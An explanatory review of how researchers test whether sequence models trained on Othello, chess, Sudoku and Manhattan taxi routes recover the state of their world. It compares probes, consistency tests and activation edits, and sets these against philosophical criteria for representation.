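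With black/white labels, the random-game model is a real example of this design. The player to move acts as the key, and a linear probe decodes the board poorly even though the model passes the compression test.

A more powerful probe would not settle the matter, because the moves determine the board. Suppose that a model's activations $h(s)$ are different for every move sequence $s$. Some function $D$ then recovers the sequence from the activations, and a program $R$ that replays the game gives the board:

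$$B(s) = R(D(h(s)))$$

A powerful enough probe could learn this whole computation itself, even if the model had only copied its input. Li and colleagues got poor results from probing an untrained network, which suggests that limiting a probe's power partly avoids this problem.

A model can also score well on the compression test without tracking the state. Beckmann and colleagues followed the score through the training of their smaller Manhattan model:

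| Training step | Locations decoded correctly | Compression score | Rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 0.404 | 1.8% |
| 700 | 27% | 0.025 | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 51% | 0.000 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 0.081 | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 0.329 | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 100% | 0.484 | 95.0% |

Between steps 200 and 1,500, the compression score collapsed while the location became much easier to decode. This is probably because a network that makes little use of the route is consistent by default, and becomes inconsistent when it starts to use the route badly. The distinction test should detect a network that makes little use of the route, but Beckmann and colleagues did not include it in these measurements. They regard a high compression score as informative only if the model also navigates reasonably well.

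### Boards and legal continuations

The tests also have different targets. A board probe is fully correct only if it identifies the content of all 64 squares. The compression and distinction tests compare legal continuations, so at best they identify classes of Nerode-equivalent sequences, or Nerode classes. Writing $\phi(s)$ for the board state after a sequence and $q(s)$ for its set of legal next moves, we have

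$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 \sim_L s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; q(s_1) = q(s_2)$$

If two Othello games reach the same board with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations, and therefore the same legal next moves. Neither implication works in reverse. Some different boards allow exactly the same continuations, and the openings f5 and e6 give White the same legal replies but allow different continuations after that.

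Different boards with the same legal continuations are most common at the end of the game. If we class boards by their legal continuations, all finished boards belong to one class. Suppose that a1 is the only empty square. There are $2^{63}$ ways to colour the other squares, though many can't arise in play. The legal continuations depend only on whether either player can still move to a1. If one can, a1 is the only continuation, and otherwise the game is over. Any of the 60 playable squares could be the last one left, so at most 61 classes cover every board with fewer than two empty squares.

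A disc can become irrelevant earlier too. Once its row, column and diagonals are full, it will never flip again, and its colour will never affect which moves are legal. A model could stop representing that colour and still identify exactly the legal continuations. This fits the finding by Nanda and colleagues that, late in the game, the random-game model often identifies the legal moves before it represents the full board correctly.

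Swapping the colours of all the discs along with the player to move also leaves the continuations unchanged. Call this swap $\sigma$. The rules for placing, flipping and passing depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. A move $a$ is therefore legal in $\sigma(q)$ exactly when it is legal in $q$, and for every legal move

$$\delta(\sigma(q), a) = \sigma(\delta(q, a))$$

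where $\delta$ gives the next state. Applying this one move at a time shows that whole continuations match. After f5 f6 e6, for example, White can play d6 or f4. If we swap all the colours and give Black the move, d6 and f4 are again the only legal moves.

Swapped pairs are less common in actual play than one might expect from this argument. Both boards have the same number of discs, so the games that reach them contain the same number of moves. The player to move can differ only if one game had an odd number of passes and the other an even number, so no such pair can exist before the first pass.

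The swap matters more for the choice of probe labels. Mine/theirs labels are the same for both boards in a swapped pair, while black/white labels include a distinction that has no effect on legality. However, the mine/theirs labels used in the experiments may not always match the player to move. Nanda and colleagues describe Black's discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and White's on even-numbered ones, but this rule fails after a single pass. If they applied it literally, a model that correctly tracked the player to move would then be marked wrong on the owner of every disc. This could explain some of the drop in probe accuracy late in the game.

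Different targets can explain a poor board-probe result but not a failed compression test, because both sequences in a pair lead to the same board. The distinction test is more vulnerable. For example, if it compared two finished boards, no continuation would distinguish them, and recall would be undefined.

Models can also generalise poorly when every state is its own Nerode class. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on walks along a line of five positions, where each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The three middle positions allow the same next tokens, but position $i$ allows at most $i - 1$ consecutive steps to the left, so longer continuations distinguish all five. The transformer's top prediction was always legal. They then fine-tuned the networks on random labels for the positions, as they had done with Othello boards.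 On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.483 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.677 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. These results concern learning a new task rather than consistent prediction, but a mismatch between states and continuations can't explain them.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

A probe can also give a misleading result because it tests for the wrong variables. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The network receives each clue as a token naming a cell and a digit, then fills in the remaining cells. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

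By analogy with Othello, one would expect to find the content of each cell in its activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes on the activations just after the last clue:

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in each cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Which digits the rules allow in each cell | 729 | 100% |
| Which digits each row, column and box already contains | 243 | 100% |

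For the last two sets, a prediction counts as correct only if the whole set of digits is right. The candidates for a cell are easy to compute from the contents of its row, column and box. For a given digit, let $p_{\mathrm{row}}$, $p_{\mathrm{col}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{box}}$ be 1 if the digit is already present there and 0 if it isn't. The digit can go in an empty cell if

$$p_{\mathrm{row}} + p_{\mathrm{col}} + p_{\mathrm{box}} < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

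which a linear probe can test. The digit in a filled cell is harder to recover from the same information. Suppose that row 1 has a 5 in its first cell and a 7 in its fourth, while row 2 has a 7 in its first cell and a 5 in its fourth. If we exchange these 5s and 7s, the same cells are full, and every row, column and box contains the same digits as before. Exactly the same further placements are legal in both grids. A cell probe has to tell the grids apart, but a network that only needs to find legal placements does not.

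Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses the row, column and box information. In each of 300 grids, they edited the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top choice changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer they edited. At the best layer, 76% of the new choices were still legal placements in the original grid, so the edit did not simply disrupt the network. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that this evidence relies on one editing method.

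The perfect probe scores are less impressive on their own. Garg's comparison with simple cues would set a very high baseline here, because the clues name every cell and digit explicitly. Since a digit appears at most once in a row, a linear probe on the clue list could also determine perfectly whether row 1 contains a 5, and it could read the cell contents just as well. It is more informative that the network keeps the row, column and box information in an easily readable form but partly loses the cell contents. Limited space may be one reason, since the 729 combinations of cell and digit exceed the network's 576 activations, while the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes do not.

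An experimenter who tried only the cell probes would have greatly underestimated how much information about the puzzle this network represents. The two grids have the same solution except that the 5s and 7s are exchanged, so the network should make the same predictions for the other cells. Checking whether it does would also test its consistency.

### How to identify the cause of a disagreement

When a probe and a consistency test give conflicting results, the first thing to check is whether both used the same weights. If the conflict disappears when both tests use one model, it came from comparing different models. This is the case for the random-game model, which does well on both tests. If the conflict remains, the next step is to try other labels for the probe. The old labels were wrong if new ones raise the probe's accuracy on unchanged weights and edits along the new probe's directions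 change the model's output as predicted. Both happened in Othello when mine/theirs labels replaced black/white.

The probe and consistency tests may also use different data. Probe scores usually come from ordinary sequences, while consistency tests often involve unusual ones. An experimenter can check for this by measuring the probe's accuracy on the exact sequences that fail, including their continuations, and by repeating the consistency test on ordinary sequences of the same length. An average over all positions can hide errors. Balogh and Jelasity found that their chess probes became worse at identifying pieces as the game went on, but overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty.

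For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed maps from rides whose origins and destinations followed the training distribution. These maps looked similarly incoherent, although more than 95% of such rides are valid. This suggests that unusual data is not the whole explanation. But the map is a crude measure, because a 5% error rate across 6,400 rides would produce 320 invalid rides, each of which could add a false street.

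If a model encodes information but doesn't use it, edits that change the probe's reading should affect the output no more than random edits do, whichever layers the experimenter changes. One failed edit is weak evidence that the information is unused, because the edit may use the wrong direction. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues also tried a version of their averaging method adjusted for correlations among the activations. It decoded more locations (69.6%) than the plain averages did, but edits with it redirected the taxi in only 4.5% of cases, far less often than edits with the plain averages and barely more often than no edit. Someone who tried only this version might have concluded that the model did not use the taxi's location.

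Small errors that accumulate produce near-perfect agreement over one or two moves and less agreement over longer continuations. If every move carries the same independent risk of disagreement, the logarithm of the pass rate falls in a straight line as the continuations get longer. A curve that steepens suggests that later moves are riskier. In the Manhattan random-walk model, about 28% of the continuations that Beckmann and colleagues sampled for the compression test left the street map. If these errors were independent, the chance that all 30 continuations for a pair stayed on the map would be

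$$0.72^{30} \approx 0.00005$$

Yet about half of all pairs pass the test, so the errors must be concentrated in certain pairs, or the model must often make the same error after both routes.

The scoring rule is the easiest cause to test, because the experimenter can change it without changing the model. The acceptance threshold made a large difference for one Manhattan model, and the way a model selects its moves has a similar effect. Balogh and Jelasity repeated their chess contests with models that sampled from their four most probable tokens instead of always choosing the top one. For the model trained on 10 million random games with the standard objective, the failure rate against the opponent that plays the model's lowest-ranked moves rose from 52% to 94%. Sampling didn't change the weights, so a probe would give the same reading for any given position.

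In the Manhattan random-walk model, losing track of position seems to cause only some of the compression failures. Measuring the size of the remaining disagreements would show how many are small differences around the 1% threshold.

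## Which criterion shows that a model has recovered the state

Researchers can agree on all the results for the Othello, chess and Manhattan models and still disagree on whether any of these models has recovered the state of its world. The disagreement is partly about what "recovered" should mean, which depends on what someone wants from the model.

### Judging a model by the sequences it accepts

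Vafa and colleagues consider a model to have recovered the state if it accepts exactly the continuations that the rules allow, however it stores the information. Their motivation is practical, since a network that recovered a street map from turn-by-turn directions would help people navigate a city that nobody had mapped. Those people would need routes that exist, whether or not a linear probe could read the map from the network's activations. A behavioural definition also applies to networks of any design, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders can't examine.

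They also argue that a model that fails their tests is likely to be fragile in use. This holds for large differences in score. The Othello and Manhattan models with compression scores near zero handled detours badly, and the others handled all but very frequent detours well. Smaller differences are less informative. The original random-walk model and its narrow counterpart have almost identical compression scores, but the narrow model reaches its destination more often when detours are adversarial.

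The main objection to a behavioural criterion is that behaviour alone can't distinguish a model that has no map from one that uses its map badly. Beckmann and colleagues raise this objection about the Manhattan model, whose impossible streets arose because it had a good map but mistook its location. The distinction matters for repairing the model and for predicting where it will fail next.

Correct behaviour can also be misleading evidence that a model has recovered the state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. There are fewer than a million such sequences, so a computer can easily store the right answer for each. The program would meet the behavioural definition perfectly, yet it seems odd to say that it has a model of the game.

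A defender of the behavioural view can reply that no such table is possible for Othello. The game has over 24 million ten-move openings, about as many as Othello-GPT has parameters, so a network that handles late positions correctly must be computing something. For a recurrent network, we can say more. Let $h(s)$ be its running summary after the sequence $s$. If two sequences have the same summary, the network makes the same predictions after both, whatever moves follow. For a network that accepts exactly the legal continuations, therefore,

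$$h(s_1) = h(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 \sim_L s_2$$

The summary must contain enough information to identify the Nerode class, but that information may not be easy to read. This requirement doesn't apply to a single activation vector in a transformer, because the transformer can process the whole list of moves again at every step.

### Conditions on a network's activations

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who also worked on the original Othello-GPT study, look for the world model inside the network. They split the network into $f_1$, which turns the input $X$ into activations $Z$, and $f_2$, which turns the activations into the output $Y$. An observation function $\alpha$ produces the input from the world $W$. In Othello, $W$ is the game, $X$ is the list of moves and $Y$ contains the 60 move probabilities.

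The activations contain a world model $M$ if $M$ can be read in two ways, from the world by a function $\varphi_1$ and from the activations by a function $g$, with the same result for every state $w$ of the world:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

In Othello, $M$ is the board and $g$ is the probe. Both functions must belong to classes of simple functions that the experimenter chooses in advance, such as linear functions for $g$. Without this restriction, almost anything would count as a world model.

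Even with it, some cases are trivial, so they define further conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learned | No comparably simple function $h: X \to M$ satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$ |
| Emergent | No comparably simple function $h: Y \to M$ satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$ |
| Causally complete | Some $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$ |
| Causal | For some aspect $A$ of the output, given by $h: Y \to A$, some $\varphi_2: M \to A$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = h \circ f_2$, and $h \circ f_2 \circ f_1$ is not constant |
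| Local | The equations hold for a subset $W'$ of the world's states |

The random-game model does well by these standards. Its mine/theirs board is learned, because Garg's classifiers, given a description of the moves without flips, could not get close to the probe's accuracy. Only the ownership of discs passes this condition, because whether a square is occupied is already a linear function of the moves. The board is also emergent in the sense that the legal moves don't determine it, since the openings f5 and e6 leave White the same replies on different boards. Edits to the activations support the causal condition.

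The causal condition has a direct connection to the compression test. Let $A$ be the set of moves with a probability above the acceptance threshold, and suppose that the equations hold exactly. If the move orders $x_1$ and $x_2$ lead to the same board $m$, then

$$h(f_2(f_1(x_1))) = \varphi_2(m) = h(f_2(f_1(x_2)))$$

If two move orders reach the same board, a probe reads that board correctly in both games, and only the board affects which moves the model accepts, then the model accepts the same next moves after both orders. Adding the same legal move to each order again produces identical boards, so the argument extends to every legal continuation. If the accepted moves differ after any continuation, either the probe misreads the board in at least one of the two games or something besides the board affects which moves the model accepts. Matching moves don't show that a probe can read the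 board, because a model can accept the same moves after both orders while representing the board in a way that no linear probe can read.

The equations hold well in only part of the Manhattan random-walk model's world. The model's compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the most distant, so in the table's terms it has a local world model.

This example also illustrates why an edit that works in familiar games is weak evidence that the board representation governs play everywhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the causal equation on activations that no real input produces. The earlier edits to unreachable Othello boards partly do this, but they began with ordinary random games, and the experimenters scored only the next move.

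Real networks satisfy the definition's equations only approximately, and the definition doesn't specify how close the approximation must be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with unreliable rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour. In a transformer, $Z$ must also include the vectors for all earlier moves, because $f_2$ uses them. The Othello probes read only the vector for the latest move, so they cover only part of $Z$.

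### When a matching structure is a representation

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem. Some theories hold that a mental state represents part of the world because the two share a structure, as a map and a city do. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Nicholas Shea objects that such correspondences are too easy to find. He argues that a correspondence helps explain what a state represents only if the system uses it.

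Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a probe can recover information from a model without showing that the model represents it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides Shea's requirement into two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure, which an experimenter can test by editing that structure. The second is whether the system succeeds at its task because the structure matches the world. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, and the frog's behaviour might depend on those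 patterns, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

The second question requires a standard of success, which Williams takes from the system's training history. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a network trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would still write that. A network that human raters had rewarded for true answers would fail with the same answer.

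By this standard, the two Othello models have different tasks. The random-game model succeeds when it spreads its probability over the legal moves, and the championship model succeeds when it predicts what tournament players do. If players usually choose f4 after one move order and d6 after another, the championship model should predict differently after each order, although this would lower its score on the compression test. Both models fail when their top move is illegal, since no game record contains an illegal move.

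Williams also proposes an experiment to determine which of two structures a network relies on. The experimenter adjusts the activations to match one structure more closely, then the other, and compares the gains in performance. For the championship model, the structures might be the true board and the typical sequences of tournament play. Performance would be measured by the probability the model assigns to the players' actual moves. The experiment would be much harder with the random-game model, because the rules alone determine which sequences are common, so the two structures nearly coincide.

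The closest existing result comes from a model of Manhattan taxi routes. Strengthening the model's representation of the taxi's correct location made it produce fewer illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model meets both of the philosophers' conditions, correspondence and use. But they did only half of the proposed experiment, because they did not compare the location with a rival structure.

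Williams concludes only that language models in general might represent the world beyond text in this way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) goes further and argues that training on prediction alone can produce such representations in limited domains.

### Levels of understanding and separate capacities

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models, rather than treating a world model as something a model either has or lacks. A model has conceptual understanding when a single internal feature unites the many ways something can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that accounts for many facts. They stress that the higher levels coexist with memorised fragments and rules of thumb, so it is useful to ask which mechanism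 produces a given answer.

On this scale, the random-game model's record of the board fits the second level. The third level would require a general mechanism for working out flips, and the local rules researchers have found so far don't amount to one.

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying "world modeling" as a set of separate capacities. A single verdict on whether their shortest-path models have a world model would hide the fact that both have poor maps of Manhattan but a working goal compass. When the experimenters set the compass to a chosen bearing, these models followed it with typical errors of 26° and 23°, compared with 18° for the random-walk model.

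Even measures of the same capacity can rank models differently. Among the three models trained on random walks, position edits usually work at 94.0% of intersections for the original model, 88.5% for the narrow one and 87.1% for the one trained with next-latent prediction. The models rank in the opposite order by their success with adversarial detours.

A critic could object that this approach makes the original claim impossible to refute, because its defenders can always blame an illegal move on some capacity other than the map. Millière and Buckner describe the same danger in linguistics, where researchers sometimes dismiss a speaker's errors as lapses of performance to protect a theory of competence. They argue that such explanations need independent evidence.

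The Manhattan study tested whether lost position causes the failures. If it does, restoring the position should prevent them. Restoring it prevented about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but closed only about a third of the gap in the compression score. The explanation passed one test and fell short on another, so claims about particular capacities can fail. The broader claim that a transformer "models its world" remains hard to refute unless its defenders specify in advance which capacities the transformer must have and how reliable they must be.

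### Mitchell's case against an abstract model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks for more than an accurate board that the model uses. The definitions Mitchell collects require a world model to be abstract or compressed, to capture causes, and to be easy for the system to use. The essay also describes how Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator shows what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

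In Othello, a map would show what is on e5 now, and an orrery would show the board after White's next move. A simulator could also work out what would follow if the rules changed. The random-game model updates its board as each move arrives, which makes it close to an orrery, but there is no evidence that it could work out the effects of a rule change.

The second essay, *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), discusses Othello directly. Mitchell was not convinced by the non-linear probes, because they might have computed the board themselves. The linear mine/theirs probes were more impressive to Mitchell, who tried with collaborators to disprove the result and failed. Mitchell accepts that the model's board representation causally affects its predictions, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient, because the model seems to build it from many local rules. Mitchell compares these rules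 to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions without a simple account of their motion, and suggests that the model could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

That last test would be unfair for almost any network with Othello-GPT's design, because the larger board has 96 playable squares and the network has tokens for only 60. Even if it computed every flip by a general method, it could not output a move on the new squares without further training. A better test would train both the already trained model and an untrained copy on games from the larger board, then compare how many games each needs to reach the same accuracy.

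Mitchell also expects collections of local rules to be brittle in sufficiently novel situations. So far, the random-game model has not been brittle on the ordinary board. It finished nearly all its games legally despite detours, and the copy trained without C5 openings handled those openings too. These results show that local rules can be reliable over a wide range of positions, but they don't refute the claim that the model lacks an abstract method.

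### Representations that language models form and do not use

A model may use a representation for one task but fail to use it for another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert otherwise. They call it flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it.

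They tested four open language models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one called OLMo 2. In one set-up, they assigned unrelated words to the squares of a small grid and wrote out a random walk from square to square as a list of words. The model never saw the grid. To find out whether its activations came to reflect the grid, they measured how close together the vectors of neighbouring words were:

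$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For three words in a row, vectors at positions 0, 1 and 2 give $E = 2/6$. Swapping the first two vectors raises $E$ to $5/6$. In the experiments, $E$ generally fell as the walk grew longer, so the activations increasingly matched the layout.

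The models could usually continue the walk with a valid word if they did so immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came in a separate reply, even though only a few formatting tokens came between them. The activations reflected the grid at least as well in the second case, so a poorer representation can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word, and on the 4 × 4 grid they were right about 40% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when given every word's coordinates instead of the walk, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

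They conclude that the representations are largely inert. Their own measurements suggest a slightly different account of the second experiment. The vectors for the words in the examples reflected the grid less well than those in the walk, so the models may have failed to carry the structure over to the examples, rather than carried it over and failed to use it. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better on this task but were still unreliable.

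These representations come from a single prompt, whereas Othello-GPT learned its board representation from training on millions of games. Still, the result implies that a successful edit shows only that a model uses its board to predict the next move, not that it would use the same board for a different task.

### Matching the evidence to the purpose

Each criterion is useful for some purposes and weak for others. Three questions that someone might ask about an Othello model require different evidence:

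| Question | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can we trust its moves in new positions? | Tests of legality and consistency in such positions, including a deliberate search for failures | An accurate probe, or a low error rate in familiar games |
| Can an observer read its board? | Probe accuracy for whole boards, plus edits if the observer wants the board that the model acts on | A high compression score |
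| Will what it learned transfer to new tasks? | Comparisons with an untrained copy on those tasks | An accurate probe, successful edits or a high compression score |

Behavioural tests are the most direct evidence that a model can be trusted in new positions, but they need to be large and varied. A model with a 3% chance of failing in each game would still complete 100 games without an error about one time in 20. Random tests can also miss failures that an opponent could provoke, as the chess models' defeats by the Illegal Move Oracle show. None of the studies cited here has played such an opponent against the random-game Othello model. Evidence from activations is useful here mainly for deciding where to look for failures, such as long rides with distant destinations in Manhattan or positions just after a pass in Othello.

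An observer can find the true board by replaying the moves, so a probe is more useful for finding out which board the model is acting on, for example to explain an illegal move. High average accuracy is weak evidence that the probe has found that board, because the interesting cases are those where the probe's board differs from the true one. If the model is acting on the probe's board, its illegal moves should often be legal there. Vafa and colleagues' tests can't show whether the model is acting on the probe's board, because they are designed not to depend on how a model stores its state.

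Transfer depends on the form of the representation as well as its content. Let $r_i$ be 1 if square $i$ holds a disc of the player to move, −1 if it holds an opponent's disc and 0 if it is empty. The player to move has more discs exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} r_i > 0$$

If the activations encode each $r_i$ linearly, a single linear classifier can answer this question without any change to the model's parameters. Determining whether Black has more discs is harder, because the sum of the $r_i$ must be multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is. A linear classifier can't do this for the same reason that it can't read black and white discs from a mine/theirs board. Two models that make identical moves but encode the board differently could therefore differ greatly in how easily they learn a new task, so the internal format matters for this purpose.

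The choice of task matters just as much. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, pretraining helped the transformer judge which colour had more discs, but made it worse at telling boards apart when their labels were random. A claim about transfer therefore has to include the new task and the number of examples the model gets to learn it.
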